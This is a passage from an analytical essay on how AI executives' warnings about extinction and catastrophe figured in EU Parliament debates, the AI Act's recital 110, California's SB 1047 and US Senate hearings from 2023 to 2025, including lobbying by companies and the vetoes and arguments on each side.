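The full Parliament debated the Act on 13 June, two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), prints each speech in its original language. More than 50 people spoke. Many argued about whether police should be able to use live facial recognition in public places, for instance to find a missing child. Nobody read out the extinction statement, but eight members referred to warnings about AI from outside Parliament.

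| Member and party group | Warning mentioned | What the member argued |
|---|---|---|
| Brando Benifei, Social Democrats | Alarms about extinction, often from big technology companies | Europe was already responding to existing risks |
| Dragoş Tudorache, liberals | "Digital giants" who fear their own products | This was the right time to regulate |
| Alessandro Panza, far right | Calls for caution from Elon Musk and Sam Altman | Safety rules were right, but should not overburden small firms |
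| Francesca Donato, no group | The pause letter, with Musk as a signatory | Other developed countries should regulate too |
| Elżbieta Kruk, conservatives | The pause letter | The Act's bans and transparency rules were badly needed |
| Milan Uhrík, no group | Scientists from around the world | AI needed sensible regulation |
| Alexandra Geese, Greens | A 2022 survey of AI researchers | Large generative models needed safety rules |
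| Barry Andrews, liberals | Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari | The law should cover intended uses, not the technology |

Some of these references were imprecise. Benifei spoke of human extinction caused by sentient algorithms, but the extinction statement does not mention sentience, and Altman's 2015 post described a machine that kills people out of indifference. The pause letter states that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose" profound risks, whereas Kruk said that such systems do pose them. Only Panza named Altman, and the strongest statement he attributed to Altman was a call for caution.

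Geese said that half of all AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and asked who would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Her figure appears to come from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. About 17 per cent of the researchers it contacted took part, and 10 per cent was the median answer to one question, which covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. "Half of all AI researchers" is therefore too strong, though most of the respondents were not selling AI models.

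The members who cited the gravest warnings mostly asked for remedies to other problems. Kruk spoke of digital minds that not even their creators could fully control, then praised the Act for banning social scoring and requiring labels on AI-generated content. Neither rule would restrain a machine that had escaped control. Geese spoke of a crashing plane, then turned to disinformation and deepfakes. Benifei acknowledged this gap most openly, telling the chamber that the Act addressed existing risks, not futuristic ones. He treated the companies' alarm mainly as vindication of Parliament, because people who had once said that rules would ruin European competitiveness now agreed that rules were necessary.

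Tudorache used the warnings in a similar way, bringing up the companies' fear of their own products right after saying that self-regulation would not be enough to protect citizens. A legislature can accept that argument without believing that AI could cause extinction, because a company that distrusts its own product is admitting that somebody else should check it.

Several members criticised the fear of AI. Barbara Thaler, an Austrian conservative, complained that she had listened for an hour and a half to arguments, mostly from the left, that mainly frightened people. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, compared AI to a hammer, which nobody bans just because someone might hit a finger with it. The German conservative Axel Voss, who had signed the April letter, now objected to proposals driven by anxiety. Thierry Breton, speaking for the Commission, said that the EU had been working on its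 rules since 2021, had not waited for "these calls" and had no intention of pausing. Clare Daly of the Left was sceptical in a different way. She told members not to "believe the hype", expected AI to bring more of the same surveillance and control, only faster, and wanted Parliament to be more cautious.

Forecasts of superhuman AI could also be used to argue against caution. Philippe Olivier, a French far-right member, told the chamber that specialists expected machines to overtake human intelligence in 2029. He concluded that Europe had fallen dangerously behind and must regain its technological power.

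Parliament adopted its position the next day by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*). In his appeal just before the vote, Tudorache told members that 300 media outlets had covered the earlier committee vote and that 99.6 per cent of the reports had been positive. He did not mention the companies' warnings (European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens*, 2023). Benifei returned to them after the vote, contrasting Europe's progress with companies "sounding the alarm over their own creations" (Bulgarian Industrial Association's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*).

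### Von der Leyen reads it out

The most prominent European citation of the extinction statement came three months later, when von der Leyen (2023) read the whole sentence to Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September. She quoted it accurately and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". The description was fair, but it did not distinguish company heads from independent scientists.

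She then said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it, and made proposals under three headings:

- *Guardrails*: Parliament and the Council should adopt the AI Act as soon as possible.
- *Governance*: an international panel should assess AI's risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Technology companies would sit on it with scientists and independent experts.
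- *Guiding innovation*: the EU would let AI start-ups train models on its public supercomputers, ask companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily before it took effect, and work towards minimum global standards.

None of this would have required developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it, and von der Leyen did not ask for any change to the Act. She called it a "pro-innovation" law and a blueprint for the world, and used the extinction statement as a reason to finish it quickly. The proposed panel fits the warning best, because its job would be to find out how large the danger is. The supercomputers are the hardest to reconcile with the warning, because more start-ups training more models would reduce the risk of extinction only if European developers were safer than their competitors, and she did not argue that they were.

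### What the companies asked for in Brussels

While Altman was touring capitals and calling for global regulation, Time revealed his company's earlier requests to the EU. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents that the magazine had obtained from the Commission. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September, the company followed up with a seven-page paper, in which it wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system."

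OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have put systems such as ChatGPT in the high-risk category if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It preferred to rely on a requirement to label AI-generated content. The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign network, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." Microsoft and Google had also pressed for lighter duties on large providers, so OpenAI may not have been solely responsible for the outcome.

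The documents are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the headline implies. OpenAI wrote them before ChatGPT existed and several months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He could also have repeated his statement to the senators that strict rules were for future systems. But in May 2023, the month he testified, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures and asked them for regulation, but said no when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum.

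Time published its investigation six days after the vote, so the MEPs who spoke of companies fearing their own products could not have known about these documents. If they had, the companies' warnings might have seemed less like an admission.

Google, whose AI chief Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement, took a similar approach that autumn. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council were discussing an extra tier of duties for the most capable models. In a paper on that idea, Google (2023) asked them to identify those models by testing their capabilities rather than by computing power or number of users. It wanted to leave the details of assessing and reducing risks to "voluntary codes or similar fora". Testing for capabilities is a reasonable proposal, since a model's danger comes from what it can do. But a voluntary code would give Google a large say in what it had to do about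 the risk Hassabis had warned of.

### The three governments and Mistral

The strongest resistance came from within the EU. In November 2023 Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a "non-paper", as the EU calls an informal negotiating document. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models (Verdict's *Germany, France and Italy agree on future AI regulation*), with no penalties at first. They argued that the inherent risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*.

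The paper could dismiss the extinction statement without refuting it, because a warning about models is irrelevant if all the risk comes from applications. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed governments for lighter rules. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the case in public. At a conference in October he had called his company's models "almost a programming language" and said that the developers who build applications with them should make those applications safe (Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023)). In November he argued that lawmakers cannot regulate "an engine devoid of usage", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his website. Mensch wrote that nobody regulates the programming language C because criminals can write malware in it, and that the law bans the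 malware instead.

The comparison to a programming language works for many ordinary harms. A bank that uses a language model to refuse loans unfairly should answer for it, and the model's maker may know nothing about the bank. The comparison works less well for Amodei's warning about biological weapons, because a sufficiently capable model might teach someone to make one, which a programming language cannot do. The firm building an application also has little chance of finding every dangerous ability in a model that someone else trained. In December, Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, published a similar objection that weak security in a foundation model spreads to all the products built on it, and that the Act should therefore have required safeguards for all such models.

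Mensch is also an executive, and he saw nothing in the behaviour of these models that justified new rules. A lawmaker who cites Altman because he builds the technology has to explain why the same expertise does not count when Mensch disagrees. Mensch had at least as clear a financial motive as Altman, since his company was just starting to sell models. By March 2025 he had softened a little, describing regulation as "in a workable state", though he still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology (Bertuzzi (2025)).

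Rights groups urged the rapporteurs to regulate AI in policing, migration control and national security in an open letter, published as Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023). In these areas, the danger comes partly from governments that buy AI systems and use them on people. The groups were asking for protection from systems that already worked well enough to use, and an executive's fear of future machines does nothing for a migrant whom an existing system has wrongly flagged.

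### The dates, and recital 110

The extinction statement came too late to prompt Parliament's first rules for foundation models. Committee members adopted those rules on 11 May 2023 (Agence Europe), 19 days before the statement appeared and five days before Altman testified in Washington. The pause letter came early enough to influence the rules, and the MEPs' reply shows that it strengthened their case. The argument was already under way in 2022, when OpenAI was lobbying about general-purpose systems.

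Parliament's text did differ greatly from the Commission's draft of April 2021 and the Council's version of December 2022, as Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* points out. The more likely reason is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released around the time the Council agreed its version. Tudorache told the plenary that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm", and that it had taken "a powerful chatbot" to alert the world's leaders. CMS's *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024), a law firm's guide, also attributes the change to the success of generative AI.

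The extinction statement could have influenced the negotiators' agreement in December 2023 on special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, so Google did not get what it wanted on computing power. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer who thinks its model poses no systemic risk has to make that case to the Commission, which shifts a small part of the burden of proof to the developer. But the developer does not need a licence or have to prove that the model is safe before release.

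Recital 110 lists the dangers the legislators had in mind. It starts with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, then gives more specific dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It does not use the word "extinction" or name any executive, scientist or open letter. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community.

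The legislators credited part of this list to "international approaches", and its wording shows which ones. The phrase about control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed at the British summit in November 2023. Most of the specific dangers come from a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days earlier. The G7's list closely follows the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had made at the White House in July.

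The companies did influence European law, but through a list of dangerous capabilities that they had agreed with the US government to test for. The extinction statement may have helped to put loss of control on the summit's agenda. If so, the warning reached the Act only after diplomats had turned it into something a company could test for.

Outside scientists had a more direct way to influence the rules. Bengio, who signed both warnings, helped chair the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. It names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, which is more than recital 110 requires. Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed it.

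Von der Leyen relied on AI executives again in May 2025, this time for a forecast. She told a conference on the EU budget that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but "we expect this to happen already next year". She argued for a more flexible budget because nobody could tell where innovation would lead. Researchers who asked the Commission for its evidence reported that it had relied on statements by company heads, including Altman and Amodei. That November a group of scientists asked her to retract the claim, which they regarded as marketing.

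## California's SB 1047 and the developers' own words, 2023 to 2024

California lawmakers responded early to the warnings of 2023. On 4 May, twelve days before Altman testified in Washington, Assemblyman Bill Essayli, a Republican, introduced a resolution urging the federal government to impose an immediate moratorium of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Such a resolution only expresses the Legislature's opinion.

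Essayli copied most of his text from the pause letter, as CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023) shows. He kept the first person, so the Legislature of California would have been giving the letter's reply to OpenAI: "We agree. That point is now." He also kept the letter's standard of proof, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Where Essayli changed the wording, he made the argument depend more on the companies. The pause letter opens by claiming that extensive research has shown the risks and that top AI laboratories acknowledge them. Essayli left out the research, so his first clause rests on the laboratories' acknowledgement alone. The letter's footnote for that acknowledgement cites news articles about Altman and Hassabis, but he named neither man. He also left out the step of asking the laboratories to pause voluntarily, though the signatories wanted a government moratorium only if the laboratories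 refused. The press release from the Office of Assemblyman Bill Essayli, *AJR 6 Urges U.S. Congress, President to Pause AI Development* (2023), describes a pause in AI development generally, though the resolution covers only systems beyond GPT-4. The Assembly sent the resolution to its privacy and consumer protection committee on 11 May, and it went no further.

### Findings that name nobody

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

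The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains four short paragraphs of findings. The first two praise California's AI industry and the benefits of the technology, and the last claims an essential role for the state. Only the third discusses danger, warning that AI, "if not properly subject to human controls", may have the potential "to be used to create novel threats to public safety and security". Its examples are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and weapons with "cyber-offensive capabilities". The findings do not mention extinction or name any executive, scientist, company or open letter.

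The phrase "to be used" implies a human user, so this finding is closer to Amodei's 2023 testimony on biological weapons than to the extinction statement. The operative provisions went further, defining "critical harm" to include mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Because that definition is explicit, the narrower finding would probably not have limited it in court.

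### Where the warnings did appear

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a 38-page staff analysis written before a hearing on 2 April 2024, reprints much of the pause letter and the whole extinction statement. It names Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, as signatories and lists them separately from the researchers Bengio and Hinton, a distinction few lawmakers had drawn. The analysis says the extinction statement highlighted the risk from "unethical AI development", but the statement does not mention ethics, and many of its signatories feared that well-meaning developers would fail.

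Staff then used the statement to answer Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which had written that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" about threats with "no basis in reality". Staff replied that this contradicted "very clear public proclamations from industry leaders and leading academics". Those proclamations are evidence that prominent people in the field worry about AI, which counters the charge of fantasy, but they do not show that the worry is correct.

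Staff used Altman's written Senate testimony for a different purpose, as evidence that the bill's duties were feasible. They quoted his statement that it was "vital" for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including testing before release, and his account of OpenAI spending more than six months testing and improving GPT-4. They also cited the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made at the White House, and concluded that "the very companies that would be regulated by this bill" had agreed to similar safeguards. This is a sounder use of an executive than asking him how likely the end of the world is, because he knows what his company does. Still, a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, so its willingness to test does not prove that a legal duty with penalties would be no burden.

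In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that promote it and often help to draft it. SB 1047 had three, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement and collected its signatures in 2023. The Center's 2024 support letter quoted the statement and offered the signatures as a reason to pass the bill, and staff reproduced that passage too. This was not improper, although the signatories had endorsed only the one-sentence statement. Hinton and Bengio did endorse the bill, in comments that staff quoted, but staff quoted no executive who had.

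The Center's letter also cited a more useful warning from METR, a nonprofit that had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. METR had said that developers of more capable models now needed to check whether those models could copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm, because it was "no longer obvious" that they couldn't. This supports a duty to test, which was most of what Wiener wanted.

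Wiener mentioned no executive in the statements that staff quoted. He argued that the largest models should undergo testing and that the duties in his bill followed "best practices pioneered by leading developers". After the bill passed, he again presented it as codifying commitments that large AI companies had already made (ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*).

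### What developers would have had to show

The spring version of the bill centered on a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

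Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make this determination. If it could, it certified this to a new state office under penalty of perjury. If it could not, it had to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a testing protocol. It could then train and test the model and try again to make the determination. Without a positive determination, it could still release the model if it added further safeguards, unless an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

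A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model before training it. Committee staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill. Developers only had to consider whether they could determine that a model was safe, and staff expected that most could not do so before training. A developer that could not would still be allowed to train the model if it followed the safeguards.

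Wiener weakened even this. The table compares the spring version, the version that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) criticised in a letter of 2 August, and the final text.

| | April | Early August | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer had to achieve | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" of not producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
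| What it had to submit | Certification under penalty of perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, without the threat of a perjury charge |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same |
| Models adapted from a covered model | No separate threshold | Over 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | Over 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million |

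The change from excluding a danger to taking reasonable care is a large one, because the developer makes a claim about its own conduct instead of about the model. A claim that a model doesn't pose a danger may be impossible to support, but courts routinely judge whether people took reasonable care, for instance after a car accident.

Under the final text, a developer would have had to do the following:

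- Before training, secure the model, make sure it could shut down every copy under its control, and adopt a written safety and security protocol that specified its tests.
- Publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.
- Keep the model off the market if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.
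- From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.
- Report safety incidents to the Attorney General, and let employees report dangers without retaliation.

SB 1047 would not have required official approval before a model's release. Developers would have had to produce the evidence about their models, but if the Attorney General thought a developer had been careless, he would have had to sue and prove a violation in court. Under the spring version of the bill, he could obtain penalties or a shutdown only after harm had occurred or if there was an imminent threat to public safety. Altman's proposal to the Senate was stricter because it gave an agency the power to refuse a licence.

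### Who was being consistent?

OpenAI came out against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, a week before the final votes (OpenAI, 2024). The company supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier systems safely but argued that Congress and federal agencies should make the rules. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that federal agencies had the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He also predicted that engineers would leave California. Kwon mentioned Altman once, for an opinion article on sharing AI with allied countries, and did not refer to Altman's warnings or his request for a licensing agency. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren and cited the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

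Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" and had acknowledged that it could be implemented (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). The first claim is nearly right, since Kwon objected to a state enforcing the safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves. The second overstates his letter. He wrote that federal commitments had reinforced OpenAI's existing practices, but he did not say that the company could comply with SB 1047.

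Two former employees made the charge of inconsistency directly. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo reminded the governor and legislative leaders that Altman had described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", which he said in a January 2023 interview. They also quoted him as saying that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation". Those words come from an email Altman sent Elon Musk in May 2015 about a project that later became OpenAI. Saunders and Kokotajlo gave no date, so a reader would mistake a private remark from before the company existed for a public promise by its chief executive.

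Their better evidence came from what they had seen as insiders. They wrote that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its internal safety procedures, and had threatened departing staff with the loss of millions of dollars in equity unless they agreed never to criticise it. If these claims were true, legislators had a reason to require what the company claimed to do voluntarily, whatever the chance of extinction.

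OpenAI said in its defence, correctly, that Altman had always asked for federal rules, but the company was much less consistent about what those rules should do. The federal measures Kwon listed were President Biden's executive order on AI, a bill to support the US AI Safety Institute, and bills on research computing and education. None of them would have let the government refuse a model a licence.

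Anthropic took a middle course, writing in July 2024 that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted him to drop the new state office and most enforcement before harm occurred, and to rely on the threat of liability to make developers careful. Wiener accepted many of its requests. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Saunders and Kokotajlo, who disagreed with some of the changes, quoted the company's view that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden". Amodei's position had changed since July 2023, when he asked the Senate to make new models pass safety tests before release. A year later, his company wanted the state, in most cases, to act only after harm had occurred. His reason, which he had already given the senators, was that the available tests were poor.

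Musk, who ran the AI developer xAI, endorsed the bill on 26 August. He wrote that it was a tough call but that California should "probably" pass it. The law would have applied to xAI if it trained a large enough model, so he was accepting possible regulation of his own company, but he was also suing OpenAI at the time and had little reason to protect it from regulation. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked Newsom to sign the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons or help with attacks on critical infrastructure.

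Companies whose heads had warned of catastrophe disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it, Amodei hesitantly approved of it and Musk endorsed it, so a lawmaker could not make the case for the bill just by quoting the warnings.

### The risk is unproven

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. She also thought that AI safety science was in its infancy and that there were no standard tests yet for whether a model could cause a critical harm.

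A lawmaker could answer Chamber of Progress, which denied that there was anything to discuss, by quoting an executive's warning, but that wouldn't answer Lofgren, who was asking for measurements. To persuade her, the lawmaker needed test results, such as those from the biosecurity study Amodei had described to the Senate, in enough detail for others to check. Quoting Amodei would even have supported her point about missing tests, since he had told the Senate much the same.

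If the danger is a catastrophe that has not happened, though, demanding proof of harm means waiting for it to happen. SB 1047 was partly a way to collect the missing evidence, because it would have required developers to test their models and report incidents. When Lofgren complained about neglected harms, she also judged the Legislature by one bill. Newsom signed more than a dozen others on specific AI risks in the month before he vetoed SB 1047.

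### The wrong target

Other opponents accepted that AI could be dangerous but thought Wiener's bill regulated the wrong thing. Andrew Ng argued, as Mensch had in Europe, that safety is a property of applications, not technologies. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a bomb. The industry coalition argued that size was a poor guide to risk because small models could be riskier than large ones.

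Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared the bill would harm open-source models, which universities and small firms depend on. Pelosi cited her when she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Li was an outside scientist, but she also had an executive's interests because she was a founder of an AI start-up funded by Andreessen Horowitz. Lofgren raised the same concern in more detail. She wrote that developers would stop giving models away if they were held responsible for what strangers did with them, and that nobody would build a product on a model that its maker could switch off.

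Andreessen Horowitz spoke for start-ups and repeated part of the capture argument of 2023, that large companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle such rules and small ones do not. It claimed that even young AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors, but the bill's threshold applied to the cost of training a single model. Some of the firm's other complaints were better founded, and the final text addressed several of them. It limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, set the $10 million minimum for adapted models and exempted safety protocols from public records requests. The cost threshold also protected small firms over time, because as computing gets cheaper, a developer has to use more of it to spend $100 million.

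In the spring, the bill covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, however small it was. Opponents called that test vague, and the final text dropped it. The change would have protected small firms but also let cheap, dangerous models escape the law. Newsom (2024) objected to this in his veto message, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

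The extinction statement doesn't help here because it does not identify which models to regulate. Altman had seen merit in thresholds based on computing power and in those based on capabilities, so either side could have quoted him. Amodei's account of biological weapons is a better answer to Ng, as it was to Mensch, because it places the danger in the model itself. It doesn't answer Newsom's point about small models, though the remedy would be to cover more models.

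Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already punishes people who build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws apply to the attacker, but Wiener wanted to hold accountable the company whose carelessness had made the attack possible.

### The federal government should act

The third objection was about jurisdiction. OpenAI and the industry coalition both wanted national rules, and the coalition expected confusion if California set its own standards while federal agencies were still writing theirs. A risk statement has no bearing on this dispute, because the possibility that AI could kill everyone is at least as good an argument for a federal law as for a Californian one. Altman had made his own request to Congress.

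The relevant question was whether Congress would act. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that it had shown no willingness to pass meaningful rules, and that if it ever did, its law could override California's. They quoted Anthropic's worry that "Congressional action will not occur in the necessary window of time". Anthropic's statement did bear on the objection, but it was a political forecast, and AI developers have no special authority on politics. Congress's inactivity since the 2023 hearings was better evidence that it would not act.

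Andreessen Horowitz also argued against SB 1047 on constitutional grounds. Courts can strike down a state law if it burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the state, and the firm called the bill's benefits "essentially nil". To defend the law, California would have had to show that it protected residents from a real danger. A well-documented warning might have helped, since a judge could have looked at the findings and the committee analysis.

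### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 but rejected two of its opponents' arguments. He wrote "I disagree" to those who said there was "no problem here to solve" or that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

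The governor accepted that the danger developers had warned of justified legislation, but he vetoed the bill because of its design. Besides objecting to the threshold, he complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He did not explain how a law should treat a model that writes harmless emails for one customer and could help another build a weapon.

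Google thanked Newsom for the veto, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Wiener wrote that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and blamed the "continuing paralysis" of Congress (Legal Dive). Newsom asked Li and other researchers to help the state develop an evidence-based approach. Their report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

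## Congress in 2024 and 2025: executives quoted on both sides

In April 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, four US senators published a stricter framework. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King wanted to address what they called extreme AI risks, meaning help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Developers of the most powerful models would have had to notify a federal body before training and obtain a licence before release. The body would only have checked a model's safeguards against those four threats. The framework therefore addressed the danger Amodei described in July 2023, in which a person misuses a model, but not the danger many signatories of the extinction statement feared, a machine with aims of its own.

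The bill that followed in December, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, also had the Democrat Maggie Hassan as a sponsor. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a press release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. MacKenzie wrote that the bill addressed "misalignment" as well as misuse, so concern about AI pursuing its own aims had apparently returned. In support of the bill, he cited polls and the warnings of unnamed "expert leaders from industry", a phrase that gives chief executives the standing of independent scientists.

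The sponsors introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and Romney was about to retire. The group's president, Brad Carson, called it a "launchpad for action next Congress". The bill lapsed in January 2025.

### Insiders instead of executives

In September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley's Judiciary subcommittee heard from insiders. Blumenthal had called Altman and his fellow witnesses "genuine and authentic" in 2023, but at this hearing he said the lesson of social media was "don't trust big tech", as Hendrix recorded.

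Helen Toner, who as an OpenAI board member had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, testified that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took the goal of building AGI entirely seriously, and that many people inside these companies thought success could, at worst, lead to human extinction. If staff say the same thing among themselves, the executives' warnings are probably not just marketing. But Toner was reporting people's beliefs, which could be wrong even if they were sincere and widely held.

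William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had just signed the whistleblowers' letter on SB 1047, told senators that there were long periods when security gaps would have let him or hundreds of other engineers at the company steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He was well placed to know this, and investigators could check it. Senators could rely on his testimony to argue for security standards without deciding how likely extinction was.

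### Vance treats the warnings as grounds for suspicion

J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, had already used the executives' warnings to argue against regulation. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy on 11 July 2024 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-732*), he began by admitting that AI worried him too, for instance because more believable chatbots could help predators reach children. He did not name or quote any executive, but he said that chief executives with "advantaged positions in AI" very often came to talk about its "terrible safety dangers" and to urge Congress to regulate quickly. He feared that if Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", it would benefit those companies and not the consumer.

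Vance was questioning Morgan Reed, the head of ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers. Reed agreed with him. He later told Senator Eric Schmitt that if a federal agency licensed large language models, the firms that got licences "will just happen to be companies that state their value in trillions of dollars". Schmitt saw an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and large technology companies. Reed spoke for small businesses, but Bloomberg had reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of his association's money.

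Vance was extending the capture argument that Marcus and Andreessen had made in 2023. Andreessen had allowed that many people who warn about AI are sincere, but Vance suggested that a warning from the head of a large company is a reason to distrust the rules that follow. By that logic, an executive cannot give useful evidence of danger, because legislators should listen to him less the more alarmed he sounds.

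Within weeks OpenAI, Google and Meta were all opposing California's SB 1047, as were the investors who spoke for start-ups. A company that wanted safety rules to shut out small rivals might have supported the bill, which applied only to models costing more than $100 million, or at least asked for changes that would keep rivals out. Perhaps the incumbents wanted a federal licence that they could help to shape, rather than a state law with penalties. Either way, Vance's account fits the general appeals of 2023 better than it fits the companies' response to a specific bill.

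Vance's view mattered more than most senators'. Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024) reported it on the day of the hearing and described him as a leading contender to be Donald Trump's running mate. Trump chose him four days later. As vice president, Vance repeated the point at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, telling governments to ask whether a safety rule requested by a massive incumbent would benefit the public or the incumbent. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee in 2024, made a similar argument in a statement titled *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

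### Altman before the Commerce Committee, May 2025

Altman testified to Congress again on 8 May 2025, two years after his first appearance. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations*, called the senators "largely friendly and deferential". Cruz now chaired the committee and had named the hearing "Winning the AI Race". In his opening statement he attacked audits, risk assessments and government guidance documents, and said that many in the industry "foolishly have supported such paternalism", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. He thought the companies had been naive, whereas Vance had suspected them of cunning.

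He then invited them to correct the mistake. The official record of the exchange is the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*. Cruz described SB 1047 as "overwhelmingly defeated", although the California Legislature had passed it before the governor vetoed it. He asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

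| Question | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
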